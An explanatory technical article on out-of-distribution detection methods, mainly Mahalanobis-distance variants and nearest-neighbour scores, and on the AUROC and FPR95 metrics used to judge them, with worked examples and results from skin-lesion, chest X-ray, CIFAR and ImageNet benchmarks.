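# Distance-based and generative-model methods for out-of-distribution detection, and the metrics used to judge them

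## What an out-of-distribution detector does

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how much each input to a machine-learning model differs from the model's training data. Whoever runs the model can then set aside its answers on unfamiliar inputs or pass those inputs to a person. Most of the research is on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

A 2019 skin-cancer contest shows the problem. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs a public archive of skin images, gave entrants 25,331 magnified photographs of eight conditions, from ordinary moles to melanoma. The test set had 8,238 images. According to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, 2,047 of them showed conditions outside these eight, which entrants had to label "not trained". *Validation of artificial intelligence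 prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports that median accuracy over all entries was 84% on moles, 65% on melanomas and 1% on the untrained conditions. The 25 best algorithms gave 47.1% of the images of untrained conditions a malignant diagnosis, which in a clinic would mean many needless biopsies. The task is hard for people too. In a comparison on a smaller set of images, dermatologists got 26% of the untrained cases right, against 6% for the algorithms.

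*Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, a later paper, avoids this difficulty by excluding the unknown images from the same test set, because its classifier covers only the eight trained classes. This leaves 6,191 images.

The error has its root in the way a classifier produces its output. For each class *k* the network computes a raw score *z<sub>k</sub>*, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

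*p<sub>k</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>k</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*)

A classifier's softmax probabilities always add up to 1 over the known classes, so none is left for "something else". *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of apple-leaf diseases, attributes confident answers on unrelated images to this constraint. That can't be the full explanation, since a network could satisfy the constraint by spreading its probability evenly. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point to the exponential, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. With eight classes, a logit 2 higher than each of the other seven gives a probability of 51%, and one 5 higher gives 95%. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its predicted digit had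 an average probability of 91%.

### In and out of distribution

Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. The distributions can differ through semantic shift, where new classes appear, such as a skin disease that is not in the training set. They can also differ through covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, such as when a melanoma has a surgeon's ink marks beside it.

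Let *x* be an input and *y* its label. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines covariate shift as a change in *p*(*x*) that leaves *p*(*y*|*x*) the same, and semantic shift as a change in *p*(*y*|*x*) while *p*(*x*) stays roughly the same. Taken literally, the second definition would make semantic shift impossible to detect, because a detector receives the image without its label and couldn't detect new classes that left the distribution of images unchanged. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives a more useful formulation, in which a shift in the labels also shifts the inputs.

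*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, gives a stricter definition. A distribution is OOD if, for any share below 100%, some region contains more than that share of its probability and practically none of the training distribution's. A car is OOD for an animal classifier because the training distribution gives no probability to a car with the label "car". These regions consist of image–label pairs, so two distributions can be fully separate by this definition and still overlap as images, which is where detection is hardest.

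Benchmarks differ on whether a detector should flag covariate shift, so flagging a known class whose appearance has changed can count as correct on one and as a false alarm on another. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define OOD by category alone. Yang and colleagues call semantic shift the mainstream target, because a classifier should normally cope with a change of style or camera. Zhang and colleagues likewise hold that a blurry dog is still a dog. One of their test settings counts such images as ID, and all current detectors struggle with it. Yang and colleagues allow an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a cautious model might answer only on inputs just like its training data. Anthony and colleagues similarly count skin photographs with ink marks as OOD.

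OOD data also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) trained on 26 common skin conditions and treated 199 rarer ones as outliers. An unseen skin condition is near-OOD because the image is still a photograph of skin and differs only subtly from the training images. A picture that has no skin in it, or is too poor in quality to use, is far-OOD. They say most earlier dermatology work had concentrated on far-OOD data, which are easier to detect.

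### A score and a threshold

Nearly every detector has the same form. A function *S* assigns each input a score, and the detector flags the input as OOD when *S*(*x*) ≥ λ, where λ is the threshold. Here, higher scores mean "more likely OOD", though many papers, including that of Anthony and colleagues, use the opposite convention. Research focuses on designing *S*, while the user chooses λ. Lowering λ catches more OOD inputs but also flags more ID inputs. Since nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs will appear, a natural way to choose λ is to use ID data alone and decide what share of ID inputs the system must accept.

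FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With ID inputs as the positive class, these two shares are the false positive rate and the true positive rate. For example, if the threshold λ is set so that 950 of 1,000 ID test images fall below it, and 400 of 1,000 OOD images also fall below it, FPR95 is 40%. Lower is better. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to flag 95% of OOD inputs, and it is not interchangeable with the first measure.

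The other common metric, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as λ varies over its whole range. This area equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. If three ID images score 1, 2 and 4 and two OOD images score 3 and 5, the OOD image has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Random scores give 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. A value below 50% means that the score tends to rank OOD inputs as *more* typical than ID inputs. AUROC is the same whichever class is called positive.

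Plain accuracy is a poor substitute for AUROC and FPR95. About three-quarters of the ISIC test images belong to trained classes, so a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 75% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who set AUROC as a standard for this task, offered a rough scale on which 90% and up is excellent and 70 to 80% is fair, though they called the scale debatable. It can mislead because a score can put most pairs in the right order and still be of little use at a threshold that keeps nearly all in-distribution inputs. On Skin40, a set of skin-disease images, the method in *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reached an AUROC of 73%, which is fair by that scale, but its FPR95 was 74%.

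### The usual benchmark

To compare detectors, researchers train a classifier on one dataset and then score two piles of test images: held-out images from the same dataset, and images from other datasets whose classes do not overlap with it. AUROC and FPR95 summarise how well the scores separate the piles. The main line-up in OpenOOD v1.5 looks like this:

| Training data (ID) | Near-OOD test data | Far-OOD test data |
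|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 tiny colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 is a companion set with 100 classes. ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and Tiny ImageNet is a selection of ImageNet images, reduced in size. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains house numbers in street photographs. Textures contains images of surface patterns, and Places365 contains images of scenes. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and NINCO contains 5,879 hand-picked images. iNaturalist contains photographs of wild species, and OpenImage-O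 is a varied selection from Open Images.

To build such a benchmark, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they overlapped with CIFAR. They also set aside OOD images for tuning, whose classes do not appear in the test set. Several earlier papers had tuned their detectors on the test data, which inflates the measured performance.

The criterion for the near and far columns differs between rows. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues compared content, so CIFAR-100 is near CIFAR-10 because both show objects, while SVHN is far because it shows digits. ImageNet is too diverse for that, so they grouped its test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them, which makes ImageNet's near-OOD data harder to detect by definition.

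Inputs that look more like the training data are not always harder to detect. Anthony and colleagues trained a classifier on skin lesions, which are reddish, and tested detectors on photographs with ink marks. One distance-based detector had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, even though red ink looks more like a lesion. Most of the 40 methods they tried did worse when a mark's colour differed from that of the region the classifier relies on. This held for small, hard-to-detect marks, but colour charts that filled more of the picture were easy to detect in any colour.

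### The softmax baseline

The cheapest score uses what the classifier already computes. Hendrycks and Gimpel took the largest softmax probability and treated a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar input. In the convention used here the score is

*S*(*x*) = 1 − max<sub>*k*</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>*

The score can detect random noise even though the digit classifier gave noise 91% confidence, because genuine digits usually get higher probabilities still, and a detector needs only a difference between the two groups. It separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%. AUROC was 95% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and pictures from SUN, a dataset of scenes, and 85% for MNIST against notMNIST, a set of printed letters. Results on text varied more. With a program that labels parts of speech in newspaper prose, AUROC was 80% for words from tweets but only 61% for words from blogs, whose style is closer to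 a newspaper's. These networks date from 2016, but the method remains the usual point of comparison.

The maximum softmax probability ignores the overall level of the logits. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, so the score cannot distinguish an input that produces high logits for every class from one that produces low logits for every class. The energy score, another output-based score, is −log Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*z<sub>k</sub>*), which falls by 10 under the same change. Both scores still depend only on the logits, which the network learned to produce for telling known classes apart. Distance-based and generative-model methods try to improve on these scores by using the network's internal representation or the input itself.

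### Low density, or far away

A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A generative model fitted to the training images assigns every point in that space a density *p*(*x*), also called the likelihood. Densities are never negative and integrate to 1, but they are not probabilities, and a single value means little without others to compare it with. The obvious OOD score is −log *p*(*x*). It requires no class labels or classifier, but it assumes that OOD inputs fall where the density is low. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) presents this assumption as the natural intuition but notes that it fails for some models, which give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones.

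Distance-based methods start from a trained network, usually the classifier. The numbers a network computes just before its final classification layer form the input's feature vector. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, this vector has 2,048 features, and the final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of them. A distance-based detector stores the feature vectors of the training data, or a summary of them, and scores a new input by how far its vector lies from them, on the assumption that OOD inputs land far away.

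Whether out-of-distribution inputs lie far from the training data in a network's feature space depends on how the network was trained. Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, examined classifiers deliberately trained to make two collections of skin images hard to tell apart. Images from the second collection, which was not used in the labelled training, lay *closer* to the class centres than test images from the first, and distance scores had an AUROC of about 40%. A separate classifier, trained on the same feature vectors to identify an image's collection, reached 72 to 81%, so the features contained a difference that the distance scores missed. The set-up is extreme, since the training worked directly against detection, but it shows that the assumption of distance needs checking for each network. The assumption also leaves "far" undefined. A detector can measure distance from the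 centre of each class or from individual training images, and it can give some directions more weight than others.

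## Mahalanobis distance: class clusters as Gaussians

The Mahalanobis score is the distance from an input's feature vector to the centre of the nearest class, with more weight given to directions in which the training data vary little. Lee, Lee and colleagues proposed it in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) for classifiers that are already trained. Its basic form requires one pass over the training images and no further training.

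### From class means to a score

Lee and colleagues model the feature vectors of each class as a Gaussian cloud, a bell curve in many dimensions. Each class has its own centre, but all the clouds share one shape. The score takes four steps:

1. Run every training image through the network and store its feature vector *f*(*x*).
2. Average the vectors of each class *k* to get the class mean *μ<sub>k</sub>*.
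3. Subtract from each vector the mean of its own class, and compute the covariance matrix *C* of the differences, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together.
4. For a new input, compute the squared distance to every class mean and keep the smallest.

In symbols:

*d<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) = (*f*(*x*) − *μ<sub>k</sub>*)<sup>T</sup> *C*<sup>−1</sup> (*f*(*x*) − *μ<sub>k</sub>*)

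*S*(*x*) = min<sub>*k*</sub> *d<sub>k</sub>*(*x*)

Sharing one covariance matrix across classes keeps the estimate feasible. With the 2,048 features of ResNet-50, the matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and ImageNet-1K has only about 1,200 training images per class.

Suppose two classes have means (0, 0) and (4, 0), and share a variance of 4 along the first feature and 0.25 along the second, with no correlation between the features. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) both lie 2 units from the nearest mean, so Euclidean distance gives them the same score. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 2²/4 = 1 for (2, 0) and 2²/0.25 = 16 for (0, 2), which puts them one and four standard deviations from the nearest mean, respectively.

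Lee and colleagues motivate the Gaussian model by its link to softmax. Expanding the squared distance gives

*d<sub>k</sub>* = *f*<sup>T</sup>*C*<sup>−1</sup>*f* − 2*μ<sub>k</sub>*<sup>T</sup>*C*<sup>−1</sup>*f* + *μ<sub>k</sub>*<sup>T</sup>*C*<sup>−1</sup>*μ<sub>k</sub>*

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when comparing classes. The rest is linear in *f*, like the logits in a network's final layer. Gaussian clusters with a shared covariance therefore lead to softmax probabilities, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the features of a softmax classifier might form such clusters. The converse doesn't follow, since features with many other distributions can feed a softmax layer. As evidence, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean and matched the accuracy of the softmax layer. This is better evidence about the positions of the class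 means than about the shape of the clusters.

The cancelled term is important for detection because the Mahalanobis score, unlike softmax probabilities, depends on it and so can rise for an input far from every class.

### Perturbed inputs, several layers and tuning data

The plain score was not the best available detector in 2018. The table shows results for a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN's house numbers as OOD data. ODIN extends the softmax baseline by rescaling the logits and slightly altering the input.

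| Score | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.9 | 68 |
| ODIN | 96.7 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 93.9 | 45 |
| with input perturbation | 98.3 | 8 |
| with several layers | 98.4 | 9 |
| with both | 99.1 | 4 |

The input perturbation shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that brings the image closer to its nearest class mean:

*x*′ = *x* − ε · sign(∇<sub>*x*</sub> *d<sub>k</sub>*(*x*))

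The detector then scores *x*′ instead of *x*. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2023) cites evidence that the distance usually changes faster for ID inputs than for OOD inputs, so the shift widens the gap between them.

Lee and colleagues' other addition was to compute a Mahalanobis score at the end of each block of layers and take a weighted sum. They set the weights with a logistic regression, which needed examples of both ID and OOD data. They used 1,000 images of each and took the OOD images from the same dataset as the OOD test images, so the detector was tuned on the same kind of OOD data it was tested on.

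They also tried replacing the OOD images used for tuning with adversarial images, which are training-type images with small alterations that make the classifier err. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, FPR95 then rose from 8% to 58% on SVHN and from 9% to 43% on LSUN, a set of scene photographs. Lee and colleagues write that their method with adversarial tuning outperforms even ODIN with OOD tuning, but at the 95% threshold their results contradict this for three of the 18 pairs of network and data, all with SVHN as the OOD set. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) reports a similar dependence on the tuning images. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the full method had an AUROC of 97.4% on Tiny ImageNet when tuning included Tiny ImageNet images, and 71.9% when it did not. The headline results of 2018 show that the features contain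 information that can separate OOD images, but a user who can't foresee the OOD data should expect worse detection.

### Which layer to measure

Lee and colleagues noticed that earlier layers often gave a better score than the final features. Later work nevertheless switched to using only the final features, as Müller and Hein describe in *Mahalanobis++* (2025). This saves the user from choosing weights, but it can make a good detector look worse than it is when another layer would work better.

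Anthony and Kamnitsas tested the choice on chest X-rays. They trained networks to recognise fluid around the lungs on scans without medical devices, and treated scans with pacemakers as OOD. In another test they trained on men's scans and treated women's scans as OOD. The AUROC values below are for ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50.

| Where they measured the distance | Pacemakers (%) | Women's scans (%) |
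|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 57.1 | 55.6 |
| All layers, equal weights | 64.5 | 64.3 |
| All layers except the last hidden one | 71.4 | 70.3 |
| Best single layer | 75.1 | 72.2 |

The detector is barely better than chance at the last hidden layer, and including that layer in the sum makes detection worse. The best layer was later in the network for pacemakers than for women's scans, and finding it requires results on OOD data. Similarly, in experiments with artificial marks, weights that suited grey squares made white rings harder to detect, and vice versa. Tuning the layers on one type of OOD data can therefore make another type harder to detect.

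To address this, Anthony and Kamnitsas split the network into four stretches and run a separate detector on each, flagging an image if any of the four does. This gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on ID and OOD images) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted sum. They tuned the four thresholds on the same two OOD tasks used for evaluation, so they present the result as an upper bound.

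In language models too, the usual final vector leaves out useful information. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to classify texts. The usual feature vector is the last layer's vector for a marker at the start of the sentence. Chen and colleagues instead averaged the vectors of all words across all layers, then computed the Mahalanobis distance as before. Average AUROC over their benchmarks rose from 96.7% to 99.3%.

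The gain was almost entirely in detecting changes of style. With short film-review sentences as ID data and long reviews as OOD data, AUROC rose from 69.9% to 97.6%. For news stories on unseen topics, it rose only from 83.4% to 83.8%. A classifier's final layer can drop information about length and style because the task doesn't need it, but earlier layers still have it. Using that information is an improvement only if the user wants to flag covariate shift.

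### Why the distance works

Kamoi and Kobayashi doubted that the Mahalanobis score works because each class forms a Gaussian cloud. A softmax layer separates classes largely by the angle of their feature vectors, so the vectors of each class tend to spread outward from the origin in one direction. A single covariance matrix can't describe classes that spread in different directions. In a small network with two features, trained on handwritten digits, the fitted ellipses match the classes badly. Yet the score works well on networks with hundreds of features.

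To find out why, they broke the distance into parts. One can rotate the axes of the feature space so that the data vary independently along each, a procedure known as principal component analysis. The squared distance then becomes a sum:

*d* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a<sub>i</sub>*² / *v<sub>i</sub>*

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is the input's deviation along direction *i*, and *v<sub>i</sub>* is the variance of the training data along that direction. When *v<sub>i</sub>* is small, even a modest deviation adds a lot to the sum.

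They applied this to a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as OOD data. The nine directions of highest variance held about 70% of the variance in the 512 features. A simple classifier reached 94.1% accuracy with these nine directions, the same as with all 512, but only 20.5% with the other 503. The other 503 were better for detection, with an AUROC of 94.1%, compared with 88.1% for the nine and 93.9% for the complete distance.

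The Mahalanobis score's success on SVHN therefore came mostly from features that the classifier hardly uses. Kamoi and Kobayashi then dropped the class labels and measured distance from a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. AUROC was again 93.9%, so the class clusters that the method started from contributed almost nothing in this test.

If the distance and the softmax output rely on different information, combining them should improve detection. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the single-Gaussian score had an AUROC of 74.1% on Tiny ImageNet images not used for tuning, and ODIN had 68.2%. Combining the two scores gave 86.3%.

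### The relative Mahalanobis distance

The same low-variance directions can hurt detection when the OOD images, unlike house numbers, are photographs of objects, as the ID images are. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, examined a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as OOD data. OOD images deviated more than ID images in the 120 directions of highest variance, and about equally in the rest. The remaining directions still made up a large part of the sum, so they added noise that obscured the useful difference, and the AUROC was 75%.

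The fix is to subtract a second distance:

*S*(*x*) = min<sub>*k*</sub> *d<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) − *d*<sub>0</sub>(*x*)

Here *d*<sub>0</sub> is the squared Mahalanobis distance to one Gaussian fitted to the whole training set without labels. In a direction where all classes have the same centre and spread, the class Gaussians match the overall Gaussian, so their contributions to the score cancel. Ren and colleagues also describe the score as a likelihood ratio, since it compares how well a class Gaussian and the overall Gaussian fit the input.

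In the earlier two-feature example, suppose both classes are equally large. The overall Gaussian then has its mean at (2, 0). Its variance is 8 along the first feature, because the gap between the class means adds 4, and stays at 0.25 along the second. The point (2, 0) now scores 1 − 0 = 1, and the point (0, 2) scores 16 − 16.5 = −0.5. This reverses the earlier order, so the point halfway between the classes now looks more unusual.

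The class centre (0, 0) and the point (0, 200) also score −0.5, because the relative distance ignores deviations along the second feature. This helps if such deviations are noise, as Ren and colleagues found for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. If they are the main sign of an OOD input, as Kamoi and Kobayashi found for SVHN, the correction can remove the signal needed to detect it. Real networks rarely match this example exactly, because the class Gaussians and the overall Gaussian differ at least a little in most directions.

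Ren and colleagues report these AUROC values as percentages. Genomics contains bacterial DNA sequences, and CLINC contains requests to a virtual assistant, some outside the assistant's scope. ViT, an image network, and BERT, a language model, both learn general features from large datasets before any task-specific training.

| Network | ID and OOD data | Mahalanobis | Relative | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
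| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.9 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 89.3 |
| Trained from scratch | Genomics | 53.1 | 69.0 | 66.5 |
| ViT, not fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 67.2 | 79.9 | – |
| ViT, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 94.4 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| BERT, not fine-tuned | CLINC | 75.5 | 92.0 | – |
| BERT, fine-tuned | CLINC | 97.9 | 97.6 | 97.0 |

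For networks trained from scratch, the correction raises a weak score to slightly above the softmax baseline. It helps most with general-purpose features, raising BERT's AUROC on CLINC by 16.5 points without any training on the task. After fine-tuning, the plain distance is as good or slightly better. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes the features that do not separate classes, so the correction has little left to cancel. Genomics is an exception: after fine-tuning, the relative distance still scored 72.0%, compared with 55.9% for the plain distance.

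The plain distance can also get worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs as the classifier improves. During training on the genomics data, its AUROC rose to 66.2% and then fell to 53.1%, while the classifier's test accuracy went from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative distance improved along with the accuracy and then levelled off.

Models that generate text have no classes from which to compute the means. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) applies the relative distance to the vectors such a model computes for its input and output. The output can help because a model often writes worse text when its input is unfamiliar, which increases the contrast with normal text. *Rainproof* (2022) argues that a single Gaussian describes a text generator's features poorly because they form several clusters. In classification, a separate mean for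 each class reduces this problem.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) improves the distance on near-OOD data by adjusting the covariance matrix rather than by subtraction. In OpenOOD's near-OOD tests with a ResNet18, this raised the plain distance's average AUROC from 68.8% to 79.8% and also improved the relative distance.

### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

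On ImageNet, the quality of the Mahalanobis score varies widely between networks, and a more accurate classifier can be worse at detection. In Müller and Hein's comparison on NINCO, SwinV2-B has 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, but its Mahalanobis score has an FPR95 of 58.2%. A ViT trained with the augreg recipe has a lower accuracy, 84.5%, and an FPR95 of only 31.3%.

Müller and Hein trace the difference to the lengths (norms) of the feature vectors. If the vectors of a class followed a Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions, as the method assumes for SwinV2-B, nearly all their lengths would be close to one value, because a squared length is a sum of many terms whose random variations largely even out. In SwinV2-B, the lengths varied far more than that, both within and between classes. In the augreg network, on which the score works well, the lengths roughly matched the Gaussian model's predictions.

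They also tested whether the classes share one covariance by measuring how far the variance within each class departs from the overall variance. The departure was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.24 for DeiT3-B, another network on which the score does poorly, but only 0.05 for the augreg network.

Uneven vector lengths hurt detection because the first term of the expanded distance, *f*<sup>T</sup>*C*<sup>−1</sup>*f*, grows with the square of the vector's length. In SwinV2-B, inputs with short vectors got low scores and inputs with long vectors got high ones, whether they were ID or OOD. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the vectors of the OOD images and got worse when they shortened them. The detector can also accept a plain black image as ID, because the image produces little activity in the network and hence a short vector.

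Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its own length:

*f*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*) / ‖*f*(*x*)‖<sub>2</sub>

Normalising a vector to unit length keeps only its direction, so (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8). The only change to the method is to normalise the training vectors before computing the means and the covariance, and to normalise each test vector in the same way.

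After normalisation, the departure of the class variances fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and did not change for the augreg network. Normalisation also spread the false alarms more evenly across classes. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, SwinV2-B wrongly rejected images from 728 of the 1,000 classes, up from 634.

The next table gives FPR95 in per cent before and after normalisation, for three networks with pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21K.

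| OOD data | ConvNeXtV2-B | SwinV2-B | DeiT3-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 30.3 → 22.4 | 58.2 → 31.3 | 52.5 → 38.8 |
| SSB-hard | 53.8 → 46.9 | 81.4 → 62.0 | 72.8 → 62.8 |
| Textures | 30.4 → 26.5 | 41.5 → 28.7 | 47.0 → 42.0 |
| OpenImage-O | 9.4 → 7.8 | 23.2 → 9.7 | 21.4 → 15.6 |
| iNaturalist | 1.4 → 1.3 | 3.5 → 1.6 | 5.5 → 3.1 |

Normalisation improves every result in the table, but about half or more of the near-OOD images in SSB-hard still pass as in-distribution.

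Müller and Hein ran the comparison on 44 publicly available ImageNet models. Averaged over all models and the five datasets, FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. It fell from 53.8% to 42.9% on NINCO, which, unlike most of the other datasets, has been cleaned of ID images. Part of the overall gain comes from one extreme case, a ResNet-50 with contrastive training (which pulls images of the same class together in feature space), whose FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Without it, the average gain over the five datasets would be about 6.6 points instead of 7.6.

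Three of the 44 models got worse by 2.5 to 2.9 points. Two were augreg networks, whose lengths were already well behaved, and the third was an ordinary ResNet-50. On CIFAR-100, average FPR95 over eight networks fell from 52.5% to 44.1%.

Normalisation also made the method reliable on easy inputs. A set of 17 tests uses noise and plain images, and an FPR95 of 10% or more counts as a failure. Without normalisation, the method failed ten tests with SwinV2-B and 14 with a network based on CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. It passed all 17 on both networks once normalisation was added.

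Normalising the vectors helps the relative distance less, lowering its average FPR95 over the 44 models from 41.8% to 38.9%. The relative distance is slightly better than the plain one before normalisation but worse afterwards. On NINCO the two are nearly equal, at 43.2% and 42.9%. Once the vectors are normalised, subtracting the overall Gaussian brings no further benefit on average.

### Removing low-variance directions

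A different fix addresses a problem caused by dividing by *v<sub>i</sub>*. If the training data have a variance of only 0.0001 along some direction, a deviation of 0.1 adds 100 to the squared distance. Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) argue in *ReMaD* that this is a particular danger with large general-purpose networks. Any one dataset uses only some of the features that such a network has learned, and the unused directions have variances close to zero.

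ReMaD computes the distance using only the directions of highest variance, keeping enough of them to account for 99% of the total, or 95% if the variance is spread more evenly over many directions. The rule needs no OOD data. Bolluyt and Comaniciu applied it to three CLIP-type networks, without fine-tuning, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and MIDOG, a collection of tumour cell images.

By their count, the reduced distance beat both the plain Mahalanobis and the Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. Most of the gains were small. The largest were on ImageNet's far-OOD data, where AUROC rose by five to eight points, for instance from 82.8% to 90.6% with the network MetaCLIP 2. On the other three datasets, AUROC changed by about one point or less. FPR95 on ImageNet's near-OOD data hardly changed and stayed between 67% and 80%.

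This need not contradict Kamoi and Kobayashi, who found the signal in low-variance directions. They set aside the directions that held 70% of the variance and found the signal in those that held the other 30%. ReMaD discards only the directions that hold the last 1 to 5%, so it can keep many of the ones they found useful. The networks also differ, since theirs was a classifier trained on the dataset in question. Directions with moderately low variance can capture features that vary little across ID images but change in OOD images, while directions with variance near zero may contain mostly noise.

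Bolluyt and Comaniciu cite both the relative distance and Mahalanobis++ but do not compare ReMaD with either. Normalising the vectors, as Mahalanobis++ does, also changes the covariance, so their experiments do not show whether removing directions would still help after normalisation.

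## Nearest-neighbour distance and features trained for it

The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score is the distance from an input's feature vector to the k-th closest training vector. Unlike the Mahalanobis score, it makes no assumption about the shape of the classes, because the detector keeps the training vectors instead of class means and a covariance. Sun, Ming and colleagues applied this old idea from anomaly detection to classifiers with many classes in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022). They found it worked poorly on the raw features of an ordinary classifier, so much of their paper is about preparing the features.

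### The method

The score takes four steps:

1. Run every training image through the network, divide its feature vector by its length, and store the result.
2. Do the same for a new input, and call the result *z*.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance from *z* to every stored vector, and sort the distances.
4. Take the k-th smallest distance, *r<sub>k</sub>*, as the OOD score.

The threshold comes from ID data alone.

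If the five smallest distances are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.1, the score is 0.3 with *k* = 3 and 0.9 with *k* = 4. When *k* is very small, the score can depend on a few unusual training images. When it is very large, the neighbours include images from other classes. Sun and colleagues used a validation procedure to compare ten values between 1 and 5,000, and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. An ImageNet class has only about 1,200 training images, so the thousandth neighbour can lie on the far side of the class or outside it.

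Without normalisation, average FPR95 on ImageNet was 61 points higher, because ID images tend to have longer feature vectors than OOD images, and the distance between two vectors at a given angle grows with their length. For example, two vectors 20° apart are 3.5 units apart if both have length 10, but only 0.35 if both have length 1. ID inputs can therefore lie far from their own class. After normalisation, the squared distance between two vectors at an angle θ is 2 − 2 cos θ, which depends only on the angle. Mahalanobis++ later added the same step to the Mahalanobis score.

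Storing the training vectors takes much more memory than the Mahalanobis score requires. For ImageNet and a ResNet-50, the vectors contain about 2.5 billion numbers, or 10 gigabytes at four bytes each, whereas the Mahalanobis score needs about 4 million numbers. Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the vectors and reduced *k* from 1,000 to 10, so that the neighbourhood still covered the same share of the stored data. Average FPR95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%, and the time per image fell from 10.5 to 7.0 milliseconds, the same as for the softmax baseline.

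### The 2022 comparison on ImageNet

The table gives FPR95 in per cent for a ResNet-50. SSD+ is the name of the Mahalanobis detector that uses features from contrastive training.

| Training | Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Softmax | 55.0 | 70.8 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Ordinary | Energy | 55.7 | 59.3 | 64.9 | 53.7 | 58.4 |
| Ordinary | Mahalanobis | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 55.8 | 87.4 |
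| Ordinary | kNN | 59.8 | 68.9 | 78.2 | 10.9 | 54.7 |
| Contrastive | Mahalanobis (SSD+) | 57.2 | 78.2 | 81.2 | 36.4 | 63.2 |
| Contrastive | kNN | 30.2 | 49.0 | 59.2 | 15.6 | 38.5 |

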